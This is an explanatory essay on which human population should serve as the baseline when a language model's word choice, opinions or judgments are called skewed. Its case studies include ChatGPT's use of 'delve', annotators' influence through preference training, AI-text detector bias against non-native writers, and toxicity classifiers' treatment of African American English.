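# Which human population should be the reference when a model's behavior is called skewed

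## What it takes to call a model's behavior skewed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users often complain that the text leans one way, for example that it repeats a favorite word, sympathizes with one political party or praises the user too readily. These complaints are comparisons with people, because "too much" means more than some group would produce or want, but the person complaining seldom names the group. The group whose behavior or judgment sets the level from which the model departs is called the reference population.

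The complaint that chatbots use too many em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, can be right or wrong depending on whose writing the critic has in mind. In the blog post *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Sean Goedecke reports a rate of 0.022% of words in a dataset of Nigerian English. He also quotes a paper on punctuation that puts the dash at about 0.35% of words in 1860, its peak, and at 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. A chatbot with a rate of 0.3% would use the mark almost fourteen times as often as the Nigerian writers, slightly more often than recent writers of English in general, and less often than the writers of 1860. These ratios are rough because the figures come from different collections of text.

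### The signed gap

Skew is the measured gap between a model's behavior and that of a stated reference population. For anything countable it is a subtraction:

skew = model's rate − reference population's rate

A positive result means the model shows the behavior more often than the population does, and a negative result means less often.

In an invented example, researchers ask a model the same yes-or-no question many times, and it answers yes in 55% of the runs. They then ask four groups of people the same question. One group is annotators, the people paid to write, compare or label texts for a model's training or testing.

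| Reference population | Share answering yes | Skew of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 65% | −10 points |
| US adults | 40% | +15 points |
| Adults worldwide | 70% | −15 points |
| The product's users | 55% | 0 points |

The model answers yes 55% of the time, compared with 40% of Americans and 70% of people in the worldwide survey. Critics can therefore report that it answers yes 15 points too often or 15 points too rarely, depending on which public they compare it with. The developer cannot satisfy both groups of critics, because any change that brings the model closer to one public's figure moves it further from the other's.

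The gap of zero between the model and the product's users also doesn't show that the model matches each group of users. Suppose 90% of one half of the users say yes and only 20% of the other half do. The average is 55%, but a model that says yes 55% of the time to everyone is 35 points below the first half and 35 points above the second. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 runs of the model and 1,000 respondents, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of about four points in either direction.

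The difference between a model's results and people's is meaningful only if both did the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for grading AI systems against people, recommends that human baselines (the human results used for comparison) come from the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. A survey that lets people answer "don't know" does not match a prompt that forces the model to pick yes or no.

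Calling a model biased adds the claim that its skew, or its departure from some other standard, is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong, but not every skew is a bias. Chatbots make far fewer spelling mistakes than the general public, and nobody calls this large negative skew a bias. A model can also match its population and still be biased. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that a model trained on a socially balanced body of English text may still produce racist statements, because some English texts are racist. They count this as a failure, since the way a society writes can fall short of its moral aspirations. Anyone who argues from "+15 points" to "biased" therefore also needs the premise that the model ought to answer as US adults do.

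### Yardstick, judge and group served

A population can play three roles in an argument that a model's behavior is skewed. Its own behavior can be the standard for comparison, as in the counts of dashes. Its members can rate the model's output, whether or not they produce anything comparable themselves. Or it can be the group the model is meant to serve.

One group may hold several of these roles and give a different answer in each. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast host that his team had added more em dashes because users liked them, then said, "Now I think we have too many." In his account, users are both the judges and the people served. The account leaves out how often they type em dashes themselves, and people who never type one may still enjoy reading them. Similarly, a tax adviser's clients are the group served, but none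 of them wants the adviser to make errors as often as they do.

Much confusion comes from conflating the roles. Annotators can approve of a phrase they don't use themselves, and having users in every country doesn't mean a product should write like the average of them.

### How the candidates enter training and testing

Annotators have the most direct hold on a chatbot. Developers begin with a base model, which they train only to continue text. They then turn it into a chat model, which acts as an assistant, in large part through preference training: adjusting the model toward the answers that annotators prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score r.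 In the usual formula, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

so that a larger difference in score stands for a more lopsided vote. Finally the developers adjust the chat model until its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with.

This procedure need not reproduce the annotators' own rate. In the invented question, if each annotator prefers the answer he or she would give, "yes" wins 65% of the votes, which is odds of 65 to 35. If the starting model says yes half the time and the penalty has a weight of 1, optimal training brings the model to 65%. If the weight is one quarter, the odds are raised to the fourth power, and the model says yes about 92% of the time, a skew of +27 points relative to the annotators.

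Annotators may not resemble the model's users or the public of the developer's home country. Willison (2024) notes in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* that companies such as OpenAI often send annotation work to countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low.

Researchers and developers draw on the other candidate populations in different ways. Native speakers mostly help with testing, by judging whether sentences sound natural or by writing the test sentences. Professional writers produce much of the text that base models train on. Goedecke, citing court filings, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began scanning printed books in February 2024. Researchers also hire writers to produce samples for comparison or to judge the model's prose. For national publics, researchers compare the published results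 of opinion surveys with the model's answers to the same questions. Users worldwide provide conversations, ratings and complaints, which developers can use in later training. Users are the obvious group to serve, but those who rate answers may not be typical of the rest.

### Varieties of a language

When the behavior is writing, the reference has to specify more than a group of people, because the same lawyer writes both contracts and text messages. Linguists therefore speak of varieties. Grieve and colleagues (2025) define a variety as a population of texts distinguished by dialect, register and period. Dialect depends on the social background of the people who produce the texts, such as their region, class or ethnicity. Register depends on the situation, such as writing a scientific abstract or a chat message. Period is when the texts were produced. Nigerian English and African American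 English are varieties, and so are Scottish novels written by women in the twentieth century.

The gap in dash counts between 1860 and today is a difference of period. The gap between the Nigerian dataset and English in general looks like a difference of dialect, but some or all of it may be a difference of register, if one collection holds more casual writing than the other. A critic who wants to say that a chatbot overuses dashes has to specify whose English it is being compared with, in what kind of text, and from what period.

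Grieve and colleagues mainly argue that a language model always models some variety of a language, whether or not its developers know which. A developer may intend to model American English but collect text mostly from highly educated, middle-class white people in the big coastal cities. The result models that narrower variety, and they expect it to work worse for speakers of, say, African American English from the South. They trace many problems of language models to this kind of mismatch between the target variety, which the developer means to represent, and the variety that the training text represents. They propose building training collections that reflect the internal structure of the target variety, including its dialects and registers.

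This position paper draws on other people's experiments, and its remedy concerns only the training text. That covers only part of a chatbot's behavior, because preference training comes afterward and can move the model away from anything in the original text. The paper itself notes that the dialogue ChatGPT models is less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation. People also call for representative training data, but *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott's response to the paper, asks what that data should represent. The theory describes varieties of language with some precision, but the developer still has to choose which one should be the target.

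### Standard English and the native speaker

One common choice is the standard language, the variety that schools, publishers and employers treat as correct. English has no official academy to define it. In *Norms, Models, and Identities*, the linguist Braj Kachru lists the sources that define it indirectly: dictionaries, usage manuals, teaching materials, the media, language tests and elite groups. He adds that the group whose variety serves as the standard gains status, economic advantage and power over other people's access.

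Kachru is best known for dividing the English-speaking world into three circles. The inner circle holds countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, where English is traditionally the first language of most people. The outer circle holds former colonies such as India, Nigeria, Kenya and Singapore, where English is established alongside other languages. The expanding circle holds countries such as China, Egypt and South Korea, where people learn English without that colonial history. Kachru (1996), in *World Englishes*, calls the three groups norm-providing, norm-developing and norm-dependent. In *Norms, Models, and Identities*, from the same year, he goes further and counts India and Nigeria as norm-providing. His chief opponent was the British linguist Randolph Quirk. According to Kirkpatrick's summary of the debate in *World Englishes*, Quirk held that a single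 standard based on British English should be the model for all non-native learners. A chatbot that picks up a Nigerian turn of phrase has departed from the norm on Quirk's view, but may have followed a different norm on Kachru's.

Kachru gives estimates of two to four non-native speakers of English for every native speaker, which put native speakers at between a fifth and a third of the total. He also observes that most conversations in English outside the West take place between non-native speakers. The figures are thirty years old, but anyone who uses native speakers as the reference for a product with users worldwide has chosen a minority and should explain why.

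Native speakers are usually chosen for their skill, but the term is hard to define. In *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021) reviewed how language researchers define a native speaker and found that they combine three ideas to varying degrees: a person's history with the language, proficiency in it, and identification with its community. These can conflict. In one of the paper's illustrative profiles, Amy was born in Hong Kong, spoke only Cantonese until she was three and grew up in Toronto. English is now by far her strongest language, but she does not fully identify as a native speaker of either English or Cantonese.

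The label "native speaker" also tracks social status. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, listeners who heard recordings while looking at photographs of faces rated the speech as more native or less accented when the face was White. If people judge nativeness partly by appearance, then a panel of "native speakers" has been selected partly on grounds that have little to do with grammar. Cheng and colleagues recommend that researchers drop the term and state the property they need, such as the age at which people learned the language or how they use it now. Researchers can follow this advice when judging a chatbot. A study of whether Indian users find its English natural needs people who use Indian English daily, and their first language may not matter.

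### Who gets studied

Even when researchers choose the right population, they study only a sample of it, and the people easiest to sample are unusual. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They cited a count of studies in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and his colleagues estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in research as a random person from outside the West.

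A narrow sample can mislead because people behave differently across societies. Henrich and colleagues compared results from many societies and concluded that WEIRD participants are frequent outliers, in domains from visual perception to fairness. In games where one player divides money with another, for instance, Americans gave close to half, which put them at the generous end of the range when compared with people from small-scale societies. A model that gave somewhat less would look selfish compared with the Americans but might look generous compared with the others. The evidence has gaps because large comparative studies were rare, so Henrich and colleagues often had to rely on comparisons of two or three populations.

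The samples have changed only a little since then. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, report an American share of 62% for 2014 to 2018. Recruitment has changed more, as many researchers now find participants through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for short tasks. Its workers come mainly from the United States and India, and they are younger, better educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population. A model may therefore look conservative compared with these workers but liberal compared with respondents to a national survey.

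Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI research also tends to take its human baselines from whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They propose measuring ability against the whole world population. Each test question gets a level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of humanity that would answer it correctly and B is a base fitted to the data. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has level 2.

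Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues give a language model the results of a known group, together with descriptions of that group and of the world's population, and ask it to estimate p. When they had the model extrapolate from subgroups to a full sample whose results they knew, the best versions made small errors. No such check exists for humanity as a whole, and it is somewhat circular to have a language model estimate the human standard for language models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead uses a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, on the grounds that real-world tasks call for abilities that schooling develops. The same score could be above the level of the world's adults but below the level of adults with that education.

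Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that even a psychology that could test every person alive would carry the assumptions of the researchers who designed the tests. Any study can at least state whom it sampled and limit its claims to those people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people formed a human baseline, what their qualifications were and how the developers recruited them. If they call the baseline "expert", they must also name the participants' field of expertise.

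## Whether "delve" is an overused word

In April 2024 the investor and essayist Paul Graham wrote on X about an unsolicited email that contained the word "delve". He said that he disliked the word, but that his point was that "it's a sign that text was written by ChatGPT." According to TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, he also argued that people use certain words only in writing, when they want to sound clever. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, reports that the post received more than 17 million views.

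Many Nigerians replied that "delve" is ordinary formal English. One wrote that Nigerians had learned such words in school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. The writer Elnathan John called the post "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that teachers had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages. Others worried that professors abroad might now take a student's good vocabulary as proof of cheating.

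The journalist Alex Hern then proposed in *The Guardian* that both sides were right. As Ugwuanyi quotes him, "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and African annotators passed it on to ChatGPT through the examples they wrote and rated, so the system "writes slightly like an African". Willison called this "a pretty solid theory" at the time.

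Hern's theory is true only if ChatGPT uses "delve" more than people do, Nigerians use it more than Americans or the English do, and the annotators caused the difference. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other two.

### The baseline behind "overuse"

The best-known figures come from biomedical research. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, studied 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. For each word they compared p, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it, with q, the share they expected from the trend of 2021 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so q estimates what scientists would have written without it. The comparison gives two measures:

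excess gap = p − q

excess ratio = p / q

The ratio is useful for finding rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Common words are easier to find by the gap. "Potential" had a far smaller ratio but a gap of 5.2 percentage points, so at least 5.2% of abstracts had probably passed through a language model. Kobak and colleagues raised that minimum to 13.5% by combining many such words. The pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of abstracts, but its new words were about its subject matter, such as "respiratory", while almost all the new words of 2024 were stylistic.

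These figures describe what scientists published, with or without help. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, measured the model's own rate. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. In the results, "delves" occurred 183 times per million words. Juzek and Ward also counted the word in several collections of mostly human text, averaged over all the years each one covers:

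| Human text | "delves" per million words | ChatGPT-3.5's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 0.32 | 572 |
| Wikipedia articles and discussions | 0.53 | 346 |
| News and transcripts | 0.79 | 232 |
| Abstracts of preprints, largely in physics, mathematics and computing | 3.20 | 57 |

ChatGPT-3.5's rate is higher than that of all four collections, so the direction of the skew is clear for this model and task. The size of the skew varies tenfold, even between two collections of scientific abstracts. The form of the word also matters, because "this study delves into" is a stock opening for an abstract. For "delve", the form in Graham's email, ChatGPT's rate was only 5 to 20 times that of the four collections.

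None of the collections consists of business emails. Biomedical abstracts also come from scientists around the world, many of whom learned English as a second language. Scientists writing before ChatGPT are a good reference for the claim that ChatGPT overuses "delve" in abstracts, but a poor one for deciding whether a stranger's email came from a machine.

### Whether Nigerians use the word more

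Studies disagree on whether "delve" is more common in some national varieties of English than in others. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found it about four times as frequent in a collection of written Nigerian English as in an American one. Juzek and Ward had earlier checked the words they suspected of being overused in the International Corpus of English, a set of matched collections from many countries, and found no variety in which those words were especially common. Chooi's Nigerian text comes from the same project. Its collections contain about a million words or fewer per country, so a rare word appears only a handful of times, and chance in sampling can produce either result.

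Ugwuanyi, a linguist at the University of Nigeria, used a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" appeared most often in news from several Asian countries, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not among the most frequent users. He concludes that Hern's claim lacks support, and that commentators associated the word with Nigerians because of their existing beliefs about African English.

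The ranking undermines the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian. It is weaker evidence against Hern's claim that Nigerians use the word more than people in England and the United States, because a country can rank well below Malaysia and still above both. Hern was also writing about business English, which is a different register from newspaper English. The collection runs from 2010 to the present, so if the ranking covers all those years, it also reflects which countries' journalists started using chatbots.

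However, if the ranking holds for writing in general, Graham's test would wrongly flag a wider group of writers than the dispute suggested, including those in India, Malaysia and Hong Kong.

### What raters in the Global South prefer

Juzek and Ward then tested whether the people who rate answers could have taught models these words. Their first experiment, in the 2024 paper, was inconclusive. They recruited 201 people in India to compare abstracts with and without the suspect words. The participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had already heard that chatbots use it. They showed no significant preference either way on the other abstracts.

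Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the design by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, a base model and the chat model made from it. Each model continued the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. The chat model used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model, and "underscore" about 29 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the scientists had in the real second halves. The excess therefore arose while the base model was being turned into the chat model. Preference training is the most likely cause, though developers also change other things at that stage.

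Next they gave each word a score according to its increase:

score = (rate in chat model − rate in base model) / rate in base model × 100 / 1,000

A word that the chat model used 11 times as often as the base model scores 1, and a text's score is the sum over its words. The researchers had the chat model write 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of notes, discarded those of the wrong length, and paired the highest-scoring abstract from each set with the lowest. The 30 pairs with the widest gaps became the test. The abstracts in each pair covered the same material at nearly the same length, but one used suspect words much more heavily, scoring 7.2 on average against 1.7 for the other.

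The researchers recruited 400 people in countries of the Global South where English is official or widely used, because technology companies often hire annotators there. Nine in ten were from Africa. Each saw up to 20 of the pairs and marked the abstract they preferred. Many failed the attention checks or answered too quickly to have read the abstracts, which left 213 people and 4,039 ratings. The participants chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

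The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied about 19 of them. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error that works out at about 1.6 points. They tested that figure against zero, but a person with no preference would choose the richer version half the time. The result is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in eight.

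If the small preference for the richer version is real, preference training could amplify it greatly. With optimal training and a penalty weight of 0.05, a model that initially chose each version half the time would end up choosing the richer one about 87% of the time.

The experiment also provides no direct evidence about "delve". Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained "delve" or another notorious word, because people had begun to react against them. Participants may have reacted similarly to "nuanced", which was left in. When the richer version in a pair contained "nuanced", they chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and ask for more data.

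Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from the Global North. Americans shown the same pairs might have preferred the richer version by the same margin, in which case the annotators' nationality would not explain the preference. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of age, location, dialect and the task itself. People paid to skim unfamiliar science may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality wherever they live.

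Juzek and Ward say that whether the models are misaligned depends on "whose lexical preferences LLMs ought to reflect". The same word choice may suit the annotators but annoy the customers. Juzek and Ward leave open whether developers should intervene, but suggest that those who want to could hire a more varied group of annotators or rebalance the ratings afterward.

### Llama before and after an exit from Nigeria

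Chooi looked for the annotators' influence in the models. In March 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies annotation to AI developers, closed its platform Remotasks to workers in Nigeria. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months earlier and released Llama 3.1 four months later. If Nigerians helped train the Llama 2 chat model but not the Llama 3.1 chat model, only the Llama 2 model should show a Nigerian influence. This comparison assumes that Meta used Scale AI's services, which Chooi considers highly likely but does not know.

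The base and chat versions of both models answered the same standard prompts. Chooi then counted bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words such as "it is", and compared their shares with those in the Nigerian and American collections. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P and Q are the shares of each bigram in two collections and M is the average of P and Q, then

distance = √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

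The sums run over all bigrams. The distance is 0 if the two collections use every bigram at the same rate and 1 if they have no bigram in common. If someone draws a bigram at random from one of the two collections, the squared distance is the average information, in bits, that the bigram gives about which collection it came from.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | US distance minus Nigerian distance |
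|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

A larger number in the last column means a stronger lean toward Nigerian English. The two base models lean equally. From base to chat, the lean grew by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. The difference between those changes, 0.0049, is the difference-in-differences. This method cancels any influence that affected both models equally, so the Nigerian annotators are one possible explanation for the remaining difference.

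The two chat models ended up further from both American and Nigerian English than their base models were. Chooi describes Llama 2 as having moved toward Nigerian English, but this is true only in relative terms, since it moved 0.0033 away from the Nigerian collection and 0.0066 away from the American one. Movement away from both fits the suggestion that a chat model writes its own variety of English.

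Contractions are the clearest stylistic sign. Chooi ranked the two-word sequences that were more common in Nigerian than in American text and that training had increased more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. "It is" and "is not" were near the top, while the corresponding list for American English and Llama 3.1 included "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects the uncontracted forms with the prestige of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school. Younger Nigerians may differ, as 87% of students in one Nigerian survey said they used contractions.

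Genre could account for much of this. Chooi concedes that the two collections may differ in subject matter as well as nationality, and the lists suggest that they do. The American list includes "I was", "and then" and "trying to", which are typical of stories, while the Nigerian list includes "of the", "such as" and "by the", which are typical of reports and essays. Both base models are also closer to the Nigerian collection, even though they were trained mainly on American English web text and without annotators. So a change in Meta's example dialogues between the two releases could have made one chat model sound more like an essay than the other, without any Nigerian influence.

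### The same counts against two Englishes

Whether a model overuses "delve" can depend on which population is the reference. Chooi counted 3.1 bigrams containing "delve" per million in the American collection and 12.5 per million in the Nigerian one.

| Model | "Delve" bigrams per million | Multiple of the US rate | Multiple of the Nigerian rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 31 | 10 | 2.5 |
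| Llama 3.1 chat | 49 | 16 | 4 |

Moving the reference from American to Nigerian English cuts the ratio of model to human use of "delve" to about a quarter. The difference between the two rates shrinks less, from 28 per million to 19 for Llama 2 chat and from 46 to 37 for Llama 3.1 chat. Both models overuse the word by either standard.

For Graham's purpose, the ratio of the machine's rate to the human rate matters because finding a rare word in a short text multiplies the odds that a machine wrote it by roughly that ratio. Suppose one email in ten comes from a chatbot that uses "delve" as often as Llama 2 does. An email containing "delve" then has about a 53% chance of being machine-written if Americans wrote the rest, but about 22% if Nigerians did. In the Nigerian case, people would have written most of the emails Graham rejected for containing the word.

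The counts are too small for these exact rates to be reliable. The Nigerian rate comes from five bigrams in about 400,000, and Llama 2 chat's comes from seven. Even if the five bigrams were five separate uses of the word, the true Nigerian rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 29 per million, and at the top of that range the gap with Llama 2 nearly disappears. There were probably fewer than five separate uses, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams.

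The counts also don't fit Hern's theory well. Llama 3.1 chat uses "delve" more than Llama 2 chat, even though Meta released Llama 3.1 after Remotasks had left Nigeria. Llama 2 chat uses the word eight times as often as its base model, and Llama 3.1 chat six times as often, but the base models' rates are calculated from only one and two bigrams. Chooi reasonably declines to draw a conclusion about the annotators' role in the models' use of "delve".

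### People mistaken for machines

Graham judged the email by eye. Schools and publishers also use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. A false positive, when a detector flags human writing, can lead to a student being accused of cheating.

The warning that detectors treat some writers unfairly dates from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the Test of English as a Foreign Language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023). The detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

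The explanation lay in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Plain, common wording has low perplexity, which many early detectors treated as a sign of machine writing. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reprints a study in which false positives fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of foreign students' essays and rose when it simplified the vocabulary of American students' essays.

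These detectors therefore penalized writers for a small vocabulary, the opposite of what Graham objected to. A student who learned more literary words could avoid being flagged by the software but then be suspected by a reader like Graham.

Later tests have mixed results. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites a 2026 test in which sixteen systems again labeled essays by learners of English as machine-written more often. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) also reports that audits repeatedly find more false positives for non-native writers. It argues that detectors largely respond to how typical a text is rather than to who produced it.

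*Different Time, Different Language* (2026), however, repeated the test in Czech with detectors from three families and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Non-native writers' Czech was no more predictable than native speakers', and current detectors worked without relying on perplexity. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded to the 2023 findings by saying that its false positives differed significantly between the two groups only for texts under 300 words. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false positives, but concludes that error rates vary widely by tool and are worst for students who learned English later.

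The largest of these tests, Park, Jeong and Kim's *Style as a Confound* (2026), found that results depended heavily on the detector. It compared manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. On originals from 2018 to 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have played much part, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether native or non-native speakers are wrongly flagged more often. One of the researchers works for the editing company.

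*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* raises a further difficulty with comparing groups. Detectors may react to the conditions under which people write. Language exams produce conventional essays no matter who takes them, so part of the 2023 gap could come from comparing exam essays with American schoolwork.

A higher rate of flags can also reflect real use of AI. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, compared letters to a dermatology journal by authors in three Asian countries and in the United States. Detectors flagged the Asian authors' letters more often in 2024 than in 2020. When the researchers had an AI polish the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the authors' background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that the detectors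 had classed 97% to 100% of the unpolished originals as human. But they object that an American address doesn't make someone a native speaker.

None of these tests settles the case of the Nigerians who answered Graham. Liang and colleagues studied Chinese students taking an exam for foreign learners, whereas many Nigerians use English throughout their education and careers. Chooi suggests that detectors might wrongly flag communities whose English resembles the annotators', and proposes testing them on several national varieties of English.

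### A baseline that moves

Any count of overuse needs human writing for comparison, and in biomedicine that is becoming hard to find. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of papers published in December 2025 carried such signs. Their method extends the earlier work on excess words. Let q be the share of papers that contain a suspect word and h the share that would contain it if people wrote unaided. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the assisted share would have to be at least

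(q − h) / (1 − h)

For "these" in abstracts, q was 0.50 and h was 0.33, which gives a minimum of 25%. Using a set of many words instead of one raises the minimum much further.

The value of h comes from extending the 2018 to 2022 trend, which assumes that people's own habits kept following it. If scientists had picked up "these" from chatbots and now used it unaided in 40% of abstracts, the minimum would fall to 17%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may be copying chatbots' style, and that others deliberately avoid the notorious words. They don't know which effect is stronger, but expect both to be small compared with direct use of AI.

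Speech can help distinguish people's own use of words like "delve" from chatbot-written text, since people rarely consult a chatbot in mid-conversation. In Science Friday's *'Delving' Into The 'Realm' Of AI Word Choice* (2025), Juzek said that an analysis of YouTube talks had found people using more of these words. Such talks are often scripted, and he described the early evidence from conversation as more mixed. People seem to be adopting the vocabulary, but far more slowly than it spread through written text.

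Juzek and Ward found that almost all of their 21 suspect words were already becoming more frequent before chatbots. In the 2025 paper, they suggest that models may be speeding up an ordinary change between generations, because annotators tend to be young. If so, some of what looks like overuse compared with scientists' writing in 2020 is usage that younger writers were already moving toward.

Chatbots have also reduced the differences between the groups that could serve as references. Before 2023, biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of the suspect words than papers from countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Holzwarth and colleagues found that the two groups were very close by 2025. They estimate that 72% of that year's papers from the first group and 37% from the second had help from a language model.

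The choice of reference year can now matter more than the choice of country. In Juzek and Ward's 2024 tests, GPT-4o mini used "delves" 23 times per million words. Biomedical abstracts used it 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.4 times in early 2024, so the model's rate is about 110 times the 2020 rate but only 1.6 times the 2024 rate. The 2024 abstracts are a doubtful human standard because language models helped write many of them. But each year, the 2020 abstracts become a less accurate guide to how people write.

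## Who decides which dialects sound offensive or wrong

Someone has to judge whether a sentence is offensive, whereas anyone can count how often a writer uses "delve". The reference population is then a group of judges, and another group may judge differently. An early case was the software that social media companies use to detect toxic language. Developers train this software, called a classifier, to predict the labels that annotators have given to posts.

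Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labeled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, though many don't use it in every context or at all. Annotators were more likely to have called a tweet "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35) when that probability was higher.

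The correlation doesn't prove the annotators wrong. The first collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so its tweets in African American English may not be typical of the dialect. Sap and colleagues state that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first collection gave these results on tweets that the classifier had not seen:

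| Variety of the tweet | Agreement with the annotators' labels | Tweets labeled harmless that the classifier called offensive |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| English typical of white users | 87.5% | 9.0% |

The classifier's labels matched the annotators' more often on African American English, yet it flagged almost half of the tweets in that dialect that they had considered harmless. Annotators had labeled 77% of the whole collection offensive, so there were few harmless tweets in the dialect, and mistakes on them barely lowered the overall accuracy.

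### Perfect agreement with the annotators

A better classifier could avoid those mistakes, because they depart from the annotators' labels, but it would still repeat any mistakes in the labels themselves. Suppose annotators call 60 of 100 tweets in African American English offensive, while a panel of the dialect's speakers objects to only 30 of those 60 and to none of the others. A classifier that reproduces every label is 100% accurate and unskewed relative to the annotators. By the speakers' judgment, however, 70 of the tweets are harmless and the classifier flags 30 of them, or 43%, a rate that more training on the same labels cannot lower.

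Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. Sap and colleagues took the pair from the linguist Arthur Spears, who reported that speakers of African American English understand both sentences as harmless. Perspective's annotators had seen only the text, with no information about who wrote it.

To test whether knowing a tweet's dialect or its author's race affects judgments of offensiveness, the researchers had new annotators label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the likely race of its author. The share who said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. Three quarters of the annotators were white. Some may have recognized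 a harmless idiom once they knew the dialect, while others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

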